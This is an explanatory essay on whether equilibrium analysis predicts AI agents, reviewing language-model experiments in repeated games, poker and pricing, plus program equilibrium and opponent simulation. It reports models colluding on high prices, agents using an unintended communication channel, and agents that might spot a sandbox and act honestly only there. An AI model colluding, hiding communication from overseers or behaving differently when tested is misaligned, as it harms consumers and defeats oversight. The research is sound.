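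Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the regress by judging an agent on how it learns over a long series of decisions. The agent considers hypotheses that each specify actions and the reward they should bring. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that specify high rewards and whose actions deliver them. Oesterheld et al. prove that agents with limited computing power can meet this standard.

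Suppose such an agent plays the prime-number game repeatedly. One hypothesis recommends answering "composite" and predicts a gain of $1.90 per number. That answer usually wins $2, but about once in 35 numbers it loses $1,000, so the agent eventually stops trusting the hypothesis. Another hypothesis recommends declining and predicts a gain of $1, which the agent always receives. The agent can learn to prefer the second hypothesis without calculating how common primes are.

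Learning in this way ends the regress, but it doesn't help a forecaster much. The standard concerns an infinite series of decisions, so an agent could meet it and still make almost any choices in the first million. To predict those choices, a forecaster would need to know which hypotheses the agent tests first and how quickly it gives up on them.

### Putting a number on the cost

Predictions from machine games also depend on the cost of computation, which researchers have rarely measured. Halpern and Pass admit that any strategies a program can carry out will form an equilibrium if every alternative has a high enough cost. An economist who chose the costs after seeing the behavior could therefore explain any behavior that a program can produce.

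One answer is that switching costs are real, and that people keep using a strategy even when they know it isn't the best, because changing is too much trouble. This also gives a reason to expect some ε-Nash equilibria, since a player won't switch to gain ε if switching costs more than ε. But this helps forecasters only if someone measures the cost separately. For software on a rented computer, the bill gives a reasonable estimate. For people, researchers would have to infer the cost from one set of choices and then use it to predict another.

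In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a penalty for using memory could make tit for tat an equilibrium if the game is long enough. Suppose that a payoff in round *m* counts for 0.9ᵐ of its face value, and that any program that uses memory loses a fixed amount. Each program sees the other player's last move, so tit for tat needs no memory. The only profitable deviation from it is to defect in the last round, which requires memory to keep track of the rounds. In a game of *N* rounds, this deviation gains 2 × 0.9ᴺ before the penalty, or about 0.70 when *N* is 10 and 0.01 when *N* is 50.

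If the charge for memory is 0.1, both players can use tit for tat in equilibrium only when the game has at least 29 rounds. An economist who had estimated the charge in another task could check whether cooperation to the last round becomes more common at about that length. Constant defection is an equilibrium at every length, so a lack of cooperation in long games wouldn't refute the model. But steady cooperation to the end of 10-round games would count against a charge of 0.1.

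Halpern and Pass propose another test, showing players a counter with the number of rounds left. Players then don't need memory to know which round is the last, so if the cost of memory was sustaining cooperation, more of them should defect at the end. If they cooperate just as much with the counter in view, something else was keeping them from defecting.

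## How do today's AI agents play against one another?

Researchers can run experiments with a visible round counter far more cheaply on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, than on people. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play the prisoner's dilemma and similar games for ten rounds. Every prompt stated the payoffs, the number of rounds and everything both players had done so far, so a model didn't have to remember anything to know that the last round had come. Three of the models behaved very differently:

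| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | at least 99% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% |

The equilibrium, constant defection, describes the play of GPT-5 Nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, almost perfectly, but it describes the other two models badly. The effort of counting rounds can't explain Claude's cooperation in round 10, because the prompt gave the count. According to Affonso, people cooperate in the last round only 10% to 20% of the time.

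Gemini's cooperation wasn't necessarily a mistake. It and Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed programs, one of which was tit for tat. Mutual cooperation paid 3 each, mutual defection 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while the other player got nothing. Against tit for tat, cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 32, while always defecting earns only 14. A model that expects an opponent like this does much better by ignoring the equilibrium until the last round. (Each of these larger models met each program only once per game, so the percentages are rough.)

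How a company's older models play doesn't reliably predict how its newer ones will. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments for *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). They describe Google's Gemini models as ruthless and OpenAI's models as so cooperative that they did catastrophically against hostile opponents. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash.

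Affonso's prompts contain the rules, then the history of play, then a question about the next move. They follow the format of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), an early study by Akata and colleagues. Newer tests in other formats also find a lot of cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias toward cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

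*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had models play against copies of themselves, and scored the equilibrium outcome as 0 and the best joint outcome as 1. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven kinds of game, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 0.5 to 0.6 in the prisoner's dilemma and two other kinds. But copies of one model tend to answer the same prompt the same way, so these scores may drop when a model plays with an unfamiliar partner, as in Hanabi.

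### Working out a mix and not playing it

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) used what amounts to the Heads-and-Tails game with a fixed sum added to every payoff. Row's prize for matching on Heads was 1, 3 or 7 times the prize for matching on Tails. In equilibrium, Row again plays Heads half the time, and Column plays Heads 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 of the time, respectively.

Foster tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models, starting a fresh conversation for every decision. When the prize was largest and the models had time to reason, each of the six played Heads as Row in 95% to 99.7% of replies. People did so 96% of the time in Goeree and Holt's experiment, which used a game with the same relative payoffs.

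Foster read 48 replies by Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5. In every reply, the model calculated the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. One explained its choice with the words "But since I have to pick one".

That is reasonable in a game played once, since on Aumann and Brandenburger's reading a player doesn't have to randomize if the other player can't predict their action. But thousands of copies of a model give nearly the same answer, and anyone can pay to query the model. When the two prizes were equal, each model playing Row chose whichever action the prompt listed first in at least 96% of replies. Foster's average was one half only because he listed each action first in half of the prompts. An opponent who knew the order could have won almost every time.

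To test whether the models could carry out a mix without having to choose it, Foster also dropped the game and told them to pick one letter with a stated probability, such as 1/4. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always picked the more likely letter when the odds were unequal. When the odds were even and the models could see their earlier choices, five of the six got close to half by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, which is just as easy to predict. Affonso reports that models approximate the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies, but averages like these can match the equilibrium even when individual choices are predictable.

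A tool that returns random numbers almost entirely corrected the models' choices in the task with stated odds, but in the game it did so only for models that used it consistently and well. Gemma 4, for example, asked for a random number in 98% of its decisions when the prizes were equal, but in only 7% when Row's prize was larger. Even with the tool, an opponent who had studied a model's choices could earn 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Foster found no clear gain against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

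### Does play get worse as games grow?

Small models do much worse. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B for equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games. It answered perfectly on famous games presented under their usual names. On unnamed games with random payoffs, the researchers gave it four tries per game and counted a success if the best one was close to equilibrium. It succeeded on 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five.

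Nie and colleagues then trained the model on solved games with two or three actions. Its success rate rose to 61% on games with five actions, but only to 32% on games with seven. A laptop can solve all of these games instantly by linear programming, so the intractability that the PPAD theorems describe doesn't explain the model's failures.

Larger models play far better than smaller ones. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that invents two-player betting games, so that a model can't have seen the solution before. They computed exact equilibria for 27 of the games and had ten models play against a player using the equilibrium strategy. The five strongest models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, chose a move with no expected loss against the equilibrium player in 99.1% of its decisions.

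A model that breaks even against an equilibrium player avoids moves that lose against that player, but another opponent might still exploit it. For example, someone who always plays Rock breaks even against an opponent who mixes Rock, Paper and Scissors equally, but loses to one who always plays Paper. Shadarevian and colleagues found that models usually don't randomize as equilibrium players do, and that the strongest almost always gives the same answer. They estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from the top models, assuming the models' other moves follow the equilibrium.

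The stronger models' share of moves with no loss fell from 98% on the easiest third of the games to 93% on the hardest third, while the weaker models' share fell from 89% to 69%. But Shadarevian and colleagues could score only two of the 16 hardest games, because the rest were too large to solve exactly on one machine.

Language models have more room to improve at full-scale poker. The *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) matched them against a specialized poker program in March and corrected the results for luck. The best model, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost about a quarter as much as a player who folds every hand. The professionals who faced Libratus, a different program, lost about a fifth as much as they would have by folding. GPT-5.4 lost more than three times as much without reasoning as with it, and its smallest version would have lost much less by folding every hand.

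When language models play each other, the score doesn't show how close either is to equilibrium, as Lisý and Bowling found for poker programs. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 in 118 of 200 poker matches and also did better in bargaining. Claude bet or raised in half of its actions, and GPT in 29%. Claude may have been too aggressive, but it's also possible that both models were far from equilibrium and GPT's errors happened to lose less against this opponent.

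### High prices as an equilibrium

Most of the games so far are zero-sum or have an obvious equilibrium. Pricing is harder to judge, because a price far above the single-round equilibrium can still be an equilibrium when the same firms compete repeatedly.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee 2026) uses a market with four sellers of slightly different products, each costing 1 to make. If the sellers met only once, each would charge 1.33 in equilibrium and earn about 0.08. A monopolist that owned all four products would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 on each. If the other three sellers charge 2.05, a seller can earn about 0.355 for one round by cutting its price to about 1.60.

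Now suppose that every seller charges 2.05 until somebody undercuts, and 1.33 forever after. Undercutting gains about 0.15 once and then loses about 0.12 in every later round. If a seller values next round's profit at a fraction δ of this round's, those losses are worth

0.12 · δ / (1 − δ)

today. They outweigh the gain when δ is above about 0.56, and then nobody wants to undercut. The threat is also credible, since 1.33 is the best price to charge when everyone else charges it. As in the prisoner's dilemma, this reasoning collapses if the sellers know which round is the last.

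If the sellers are patient enough, the same threat supports every price between 1.33 and 2.05. Equilibrium therefore predicts very little about the price, but it predicts what happens after a price cut, which experimenters can test.

The first well-known evidence came from Q-learning, an older kind of learning algorithm. A Q-learning seller keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates the estimates with what it earns. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that two such sellers that couldn't communicate arrived at prices above the one-round equilibrium. According to Lee, the learned strategies punished price cuts and later returned to the high price. Critics reply that similar prices can arise because the algorithms haven't tried enough alternatives and so may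 be missing a profitable price cut.

Q-learning also needs long and costly training, so a shop is unlikely to use it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced it with language models and instructed them in plain language to maximize long-run profit. The models couldn't communicate, and nothing in the prompt suggested colluding. Pairs of models quickly reached prices above the one-round equilibrium. In an August 2026 update, Fish and colleagues found the same with GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting.

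Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in two ways. They analyzed the price histories statistically and found that after a rival set a low price, a model also set low prices for several rounds, with the response weakening each round. They also restarted the simulation from an earlier point, replacing the model's written reasoning with text about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices, so reasoning about avoiding price wars at least partly caused the high prices.

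This is consistent with an equilibrium sustained by threats, but it doesn't show that a price cut would have lost money. A researcher could check that by rewinding the simulation again, forcing one seller to undercut, and comparing its profit over the following rounds with its profit in the original run.

Lee's results give a reason to run that check. He used four cheap models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and told them the game would last an unknown number of rounds. Groups of four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit a monopolist would make. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT-5 Nano captured none, because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

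In mixed markets, Gemini charged the most, while its Claude and DeepSeek rivals priced a few cents lower and earned more. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its price only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut it. The threat of retaliation was therefore weak, so Gemini's high price may have been a habit that its rivals exploited rather than part of an equilibrium.

GPT-5 Nano plays the equilibrium almost perfectly in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma but is far from it in Lee's market. The two experiments may have used different reasoning settings, but a forecaster who had labeled the model competitive after the first would have wrongly expected low prices in the second.

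### Markets with many traders

The double auction, in which buyers and sellers post offers and trade whenever two of them agree, gives economists a good benchmark for markets. People in laboratory double auctions usually get close to the competitive price, at which supply equals demand. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that language models converge less well than people do, even though an experimenter can find the competitive price by sorting the buyers' values and the sellers' costs. A higher price is therefore weak evidence that language models are colluding, since they may fail to reach the competitive price for other reasons.

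*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a larger market in which some agents shop for consumers and others represent businesses. The best models came close to the greatest possible benefit for everyone, but only when the search for businesses worked ideally. This result measures efficiency rather than equilibrium, and a market can have either without the other. But it suggests that a forecast for such a market has to include how agents find each other, which a payoff table leaves out.

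### Computation, habits or the prompt?

A model may depart from equilibrium because it can't work out a good move, because training left it with a habit such as cooperating, or because the prompt pushes it toward certain moves. These causes can produce the same choices, so experimenters have to vary one at a time to tell them apart.

Shadarevian and colleagues gave some models a full description of the opponent's program. On five solved games, GPT-5.4 then did as well as the best possible response, within the margin of error, but without the description it got only 81% of the way from the worst response to the best. Much of its shortfall therefore came from missing information about the opponent rather than an inability to calculate a reply. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) similarly reports that most models can follow an explicit instruction to play a best response,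 but tend to cooperate when the game has several rounds and isn't zero-sum.

The cleanest way to test whether a model is acting from habit is to reword the game without changing its payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) ran this test on older open models in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. When asked for an immediate answer, the three larger models cooperated in all 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, even though the prompt identified mutual defection as the equilibrium. They no longer cooperated every time when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". In a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, the researchers shifted the choice from defection to near-certain cooperation by adjusting a single internal quantity.

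Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the words, rather than a lack of competence, suppress equilibrium play, but their data are less clear. The best model came close to an equilibrium in only 42% of 48 random games with neutral labels, and another never did. The words explain the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but these models also seem generally unable to find equilibria.

Newer models cooperate even without the words. When Affonso labeled the actions with neutral letters, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves a game's equilibria unchanged, yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that such changes of scale substantially shifted how often five commercial models cooperated, and that the effect depended on the language of the prompt. But in Foster's game, a tenfold increase in the base prize changed no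 model's average by more than 4.4 percentage points.

Affonso's cooperation rates range from 1.5% to 71.5% across models, even though companies train their models on much of the same text, so learning from human writing probably isn't enough to explain why models cooperate. He suspects that the differences come from the later stage of training, in which each company shapes how its model behaves, though he notes that his data can't prove it. Researchers could test this by having the same model play before and after that stage.

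The effect of the prompt is the easiest to isolate, because an experimenter can rewrite a sentence without changing the model. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in a few lines. One repeated that long-run profit was what mattered, and the other mentioned that a lower price could sell more. Both led to prices above the one-round equilibrium, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Two firms using the same model could therefore end up with quite different prices because of a line in the prompt that neither thought important.

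Some apparent departures from equilibrium, and some apparent successes, come from the experimenter's software. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its earlier version, for which the software had cut off the models' answers after 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the software recorded empty or unfinished answers as defections, and these made up 78% of the entries for a model called Kimi K2. The corrected paper withdraws its earlier claim that Kimi K2 showed "strategic defection timing".

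## Will equilibrium analysis predict highly capable AI systems?

Many of the failures in these experiments could disappear as models improve. The best model that Shadarevian and colleagues tested already made very few moves that lost to an equilibrium player. A more capable model might also randomize properly and play the same way however the prompt is worded. An economist could then expect equilibrium to predict AI systems better than it predicts people.

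### Practice, solvers and competition

Software can practice far more than people can. With 50 actions, exponential weights brings a player's regret down to 0.01 in about 20,000 rounds. Someone who plays once a day would need 55 years, while a program that simulates a thousand rounds a second would need 20 seconds.

An agent that can run code doesn't have to find an equilibrium by reasoning either. In a two-player zero-sum game, it can write a linear program, solve it and play the resulting strategy, as long as it uses the tool consistently. Some of the models in Foster's experiment did not.

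Competition may push in the same direction. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers and users can discard agents that perform badly. Agents can also change much faster than organisms, because developers can retrain them or rewrite their prompts.

If agents do become better optimizers, an equilibrium that is bad for them may come to predict their behavior well. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) describe two agents that each provide part of a service. Each agent chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the lower of the two is the quality of the service. Both agents receive a payoff equal to the service's quality, and the one that chose the lower quality gets a bonus of 4. If they choose the same quality, they split the bonus.

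If both choose 7, each earns 9, but an agent that drops to 6 earns 10. Whenever both choose the same number above 0, either agent can earn 1 more by going one lower. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and earn 2, even though the agents' goals nearly match those of the people they serve. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms to reach this equilibrium.

Low regret alone doesn't guarantee that highly capable AI systems will behave as equilibrium analysis predicts. Suppose that in each round both agents choose the same quality, drawn at random from 0 to 7. Each gets an average payoff of 5.5, and no fixed quality would have averaged more than 4.5 against those draws, so neither has any regret. Two copies of a model that shared their random numbers could play this way until one of them learned to choose a quality one lower than the number it drew.

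### More computing power, but a bigger game

If solving a game takes 2ⁿ steps, a thousandfold gain in computing power raises the largest feasible *n* by only about 10. The same gain allows only five more actions per player if the method searches every pair of supports.

A capable system might instead find a better algorithm, as OpenAI's Codex did for Li and Li. Even if PPAD is hard, such an algorithm could be fast on most of the games agents play.

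However, capable agents can also make the game bigger. Two sellers that each choose from 20 prices are playing a small game. But a more sophisticated seller might choose a rule that sets its price for each of the 20 prices its rival could have charged last time. There are 20²⁰ such rules, or about 10²⁶. If the rival tries to predict which rule the seller is using, it needs a strategy that takes all of them into account.

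Agents can also invent actions that are missing from the game a forecaster analyzes, and even a perfect solution to that game would not predict them. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which agents that learned to play hide-and-seek against each other developed sophisticated ways of using tools. They warn that this kind of mutual adaptation could be open-ended and therefore fundamentally unpredictable.

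Greater ability should therefore improve equilibrium predictions most where the rules limit what agents can do, as in poker, where players can't add new cards. It should help less when two agents negotiate a contract, because they can always propose another clause.

### Copies don't choose independently

In a Nash equilibrium, players who randomize do so independently, but copies of one model may not, because they tend to give the same answer to the same prompt.

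In the Hawk–Dove game, players who independently choose Hawk half the time are at an equilibrium and get an average payoff of 1/2. If two copies of an agent also choose Hawk half the time but always make the same choice, they average 0, because they get 1 each as Doves and −1 each as Hawks. A forecaster who checked only how often each agent chose Hawk would think the equilibrium prediction had succeeded.

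Correlation can also change what an agent has reason to do. Take a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets nothing. Suppose an agent believes its opponent will make the same choice with probability *p*. It should then expect 3*p* from cooperating and *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*, from defecting, so cooperation looks better whenever *p* is above 2/3.

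Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theorists accept it because an agent's choice is evidence about what a near-copy will do. Causal decision theorists reject it because the choice doesn't affect the copy, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does. The usual equilibrium analysis gives the same answer as causal decision theory.

Conitzer and Oesterheld note that people almost never face an exact copy of themselves, but software easily could, for example if two customers send the same agent to bargain for them. They cite work in which one common kind of learning algorithm behaves more like a causal reasoner, and other work where different methods lead to evidential behavior. A forecaster would therefore need to know how the agents were trained, even if the payoffs were clear.

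### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents can also show each other their source code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

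If both do, the texts match and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the two programs form a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the players choose programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. Here it produces mutual cooperation even though the underlying game is played only once.

The same trick supports many other outcomes. Let *x* and *y* be the probabilities that Row and Column cooperate. Row then averages 1 − *x* + 3*y*, and Column averages 1 − *y* + 3*x*. Matching programs can hold the players to any *x* and *y* that give both at least 1, because a player who deviates gets at most 1. For example, if Row always cooperates and Column cooperates a third of the time, Row averages 1 and Column about 3.67. Tennenholtz proved that in any game, programs can support every combination of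 mixed strategies that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could hold them to.

An equilibrium is easy to compute when two players' programs can read each other's text. Linear programming finds each player's safe mix of actions, which gives them the best guaranteed payoff, and a punishing mix, which holds the other player down to their own guaranteed payoff. Both players can submit a program that plays the safe mix if the texts match and the punishing mix if they don't. This works in every two-player game, including those whose ordinary Nash equilibria are hard to find.

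The difficulty now is agreeing on one of the equilibria. If Row submits a program for equal cooperation and Column submits one for the outcome that gives Column 3.67, the programs' texts don't match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1.

Even players who want the same outcome can fail in this way. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one program is in C++ and the other in Python, they will defect against each other. It describes programs that avoid this by searching for a proof that the other program will cooperate.

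A simpler program, which Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019, cooperates immediately with probability 1%. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program and copies its move. If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after about 100 runs on average, and both cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets 1.03 on average, compared with 3 for one that always cooperates.

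This simple version works poorly with three players because the number of simulations grows quickly. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that if each program simulates both of the others, every run starts almost two new ones on average. The tenth layer would typically contain more than 900 simulations.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests having a language model read the opponent's program and judge what it is likely to do, which is more practical than a formal proof. That may work for short programs. But if the opponent is itself a language model, it consists mostly of billions of numbers, and the practical way to find out what it will do is to run it.

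### Running the opponent first

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In one example, Alice must decide whether to let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it cheats, she loses all her savings and the company gains $150,000. Without simulation, Alice declines in every equilibrium.

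Now suppose Alice can spend $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do, and the AI can't tell that it is in a sandbox. Let *d* be the probability that the company has told it to cheat. In thousands of dollars, Alice's choices are worth:

| Alice's choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Trust the AI without checking | 25 − 125*d* |
| Simulate it, then trust it only if it is honest | 18 − 25*d* |
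| Walk away | 0 |

In the new equilibrium, trusting and simulating are equally good for Alice, so *d* is 7%. The company must also be indifferent between an honest and a dishonest AI. An honest AI always earns the company $25,000, while a dishonest one earns $150,000 if Alice doesn't check and nothing if she does. Alice therefore trusts the AI one time in six and simulates it the other five. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

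If the price of simulation fell to $1,000, the company would cheat 1% of the time instead of 7%, but Alice would not simulate more often. She would still simulate five times in six, because that rate depends only on the company's payoffs.

Another equilibrium remains, in which the AI is so likely to cheat that Alice walks away without simulating it. So the ability to simulate makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it.

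Simulation can even hurt both players. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, two partners would earn 100 each from a joint project, and one of them would then protect the money with a password. If the other partner could simulate that choice of password, they could learn it and steal the money, so the project would never start.

How hard these games are to solve depends on their payoffs. If the payoffs are independent random numbers and simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, a computer can find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. For other payoffs, Kovařík and colleagues show that games with simulation can be as hard to solve as any game. They also prove that it is co-NP-hard to tell whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the game without simulation. *Game Theory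 with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) finds that a similar question is NP-hard when the simulator can't predict how the other player's random choices will turn out.

All this assumes that the simulation is accurate. A company could give Alice fake code or change the real code afterwards. A capable agent might also recognize the sandbox and behave honestly only there.

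An agent that can't tell whether it is in a simulation has to estimate the probability. Suppose it knows that its opponent simulates it once with probability one-half and otherwise doesn't simulate it. When the agent is about to act, some philosophers would say the probability that there was no simulation is one-half. Others would say one-third, because simulation creates an additional occasion on which the agent finds itself about to act. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that, roughly, the first answer leads to good decisions when combined with evidential decision theory, and the second when combined with causal decision theory. A forecaster who wants to predict how honest such an agent will be may therefore need to know how it reasons about being in a simulation.

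Agents could also agree to jointly simulate their encounter, and the simulated agents could do the same. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) shows that this is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, which again allows a huge range of equilibria. Some are worse for the players than the equilibria of the original game, although, according to the paper, players would probably use joint simulation only when they all hope to gain from it.

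### Replacing the mediator

A correlated equilibrium seems to require a trusted mediator who gives each player a private recommendation. In 2000, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed that two players with limited computing power can use cryptography instead. Suppose the players of the Hawk–Dove game want a random choice among Hawk–Dove, Dove–Hawk and Dove–Dove, with each learning only their own part. The basic protocol works like this:

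1. Row puts the three pairs in a random order, encrypts each recommendation separately, and sends the list to Column.
2. Column picks a pair without being able to read it. Column disguises Row's half so that Row can't tell which pair it came from, adds a secret number to the other half, and sends both back.
3. Row decrypts both halves. One is Row's recommendation. The other is meaningless to Row because of the secret number, so Row returns it to Column.
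4. Column subtracts the secret number and reads the other recommendation.

The encryption must let Column add a number to a message without decrypting it. Further checks stop the players from cheating during the protocol. If both follow their recommendations, each gets 1 on average, compared with 1/2 if they randomize independently.

Players also need a reason not to abandon the protocol halfway. The usual reason is the threat of punishment by the other player, but carrying out that threat may hurt the punisher too. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen prove in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that for some two-player games, no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without relying on empty threats.

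People would find these steps tedious, but software could carry them out. A forecaster therefore shouldn't rule out correlated equilibria just because there is no mediator.

### Which equilibrium, if any?

Conitzer and Oesterheld still regard game theory as the right tool for analyzing advanced AI, but they think its foundations need new work. They stress that a forecaster who can't control the agents would want to know all the equilibria, not just one. The agents may also fail to reach any equilibrium. If each agent plays its part in a different equilibrium that slightly favors it, the combination may be neither an equilibrium nor good for anyone.

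Hammond and colleagues tested such a mismatch with GPT-3.5, now an old model. They trained one version to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. Together, the two versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each convention is an equilibrium that is easy to find. The agents failed because they had learned different ones, and neither could have used more computing power to work out which one the other was using.

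A forecaster may be able to narrow down the equilibria by studying how the agents learn. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms reached mutual defection in repeated games and program games, even though cooperation was also an equilibrium. But the language models that Fish and colleagues tested settled on high prices, which is a form of cooperation between sellers, so this pattern doesn't hold for every kind of agent.

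Small errors in the payoffs can also matter. In a 2015 model by Moon and Conitzer, players on a social network hear about each other's defections. A small change in the payoffs may shrink the largest group that can sustain cooperation from everyone to no one.

Hammond and colleagues, who include Conitzer and Oesterheld, consider a static equilibrium too limited for agents that keep adapting to one another. They propose studying how the agents' strategies change over time. The strategies may cycle, become chaotic or shift abruptly. Their example of a feedback loop is the flash crash of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. Hammond and colleagues warn that such episodes could get worse if a few models decide for a vast number of agents, because many of those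 agents might then buy or sell at once.

If a market can lose that much in 15 minutes, knowing that it would eventually have settled may not be very reassuring. To forecast such an event, an economist needs to know how fast the agents react and how similar they are, and a payoff table includes neither.

### What forecasters can use

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of a July incident at OpenAI, reports that agents communicated through a channel that was not part of the intended setup. Forecasters therefore have to identify the game the agents are actually playing before they can use an equilibrium to predict behavior.

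Researchers can look for the right game by building it from simulations, starting with only a few strategies. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* describes how they can then extend it. They find an equilibrium, search for a new strategy that would do better against it, add that strategy to the game and repeat. If a search finds nothing better, they have some evidence that the equilibrium would remain one if more strategies were added, but only strategies of the kinds the search could find.

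This method suits AI agents well because researchers can put the actual agents into the simulator instead of guessing how they behave. It has helped explain competitions between trading programs, such as a 2003 tournament in which the programs repeatedly drove prices down to ruinous levels.

Estimating payoffs by simulation can take a lot of computing, however. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, estimating one average payoff to within 0.01 with 95% confidence can take almost 10,000 runs. Ten interchangeable agents choosing among three strategies can produce 66 combinations, which could take more than 600,000 runs in total. The simulator may also leave out something important about the real setting, and more runs won't correct that.

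Forecasters who care only about the overall result can sometimes use a bound that holds for any low-regret play instead of choosing an equilibrium. In the road example, that bound is 2.5 times the best total travel time. Such a bound also covers copies that make correlated choices, because a coarse correlated equilibrium allows any correlation. But it applies only if the agents have low regret, which researchers can check from a record of play if they can work out what each agent would have earned from its other actions.

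The most direct approach is to test the agents a company plans to deploy, with the prompts and tools they will have. Hammond and colleagues say that developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, and recommend testing them with a wide variety of other agents, including hostile ones. Researchers could also keep an agent fixed and train an opponent to exploit it, which gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability even in a game nobody can solve.

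AI agents are easier to test in this way than people, because researchers can restart them from the same point and change one thing at a time. However, the results apply most clearly to the agents and partners in the test. If a company changes the model or a rival introduces a new kind of agent, researchers need to test again. They also need to check whether the agents can tell a test from real use, since agents that can may behave differently once deployed.
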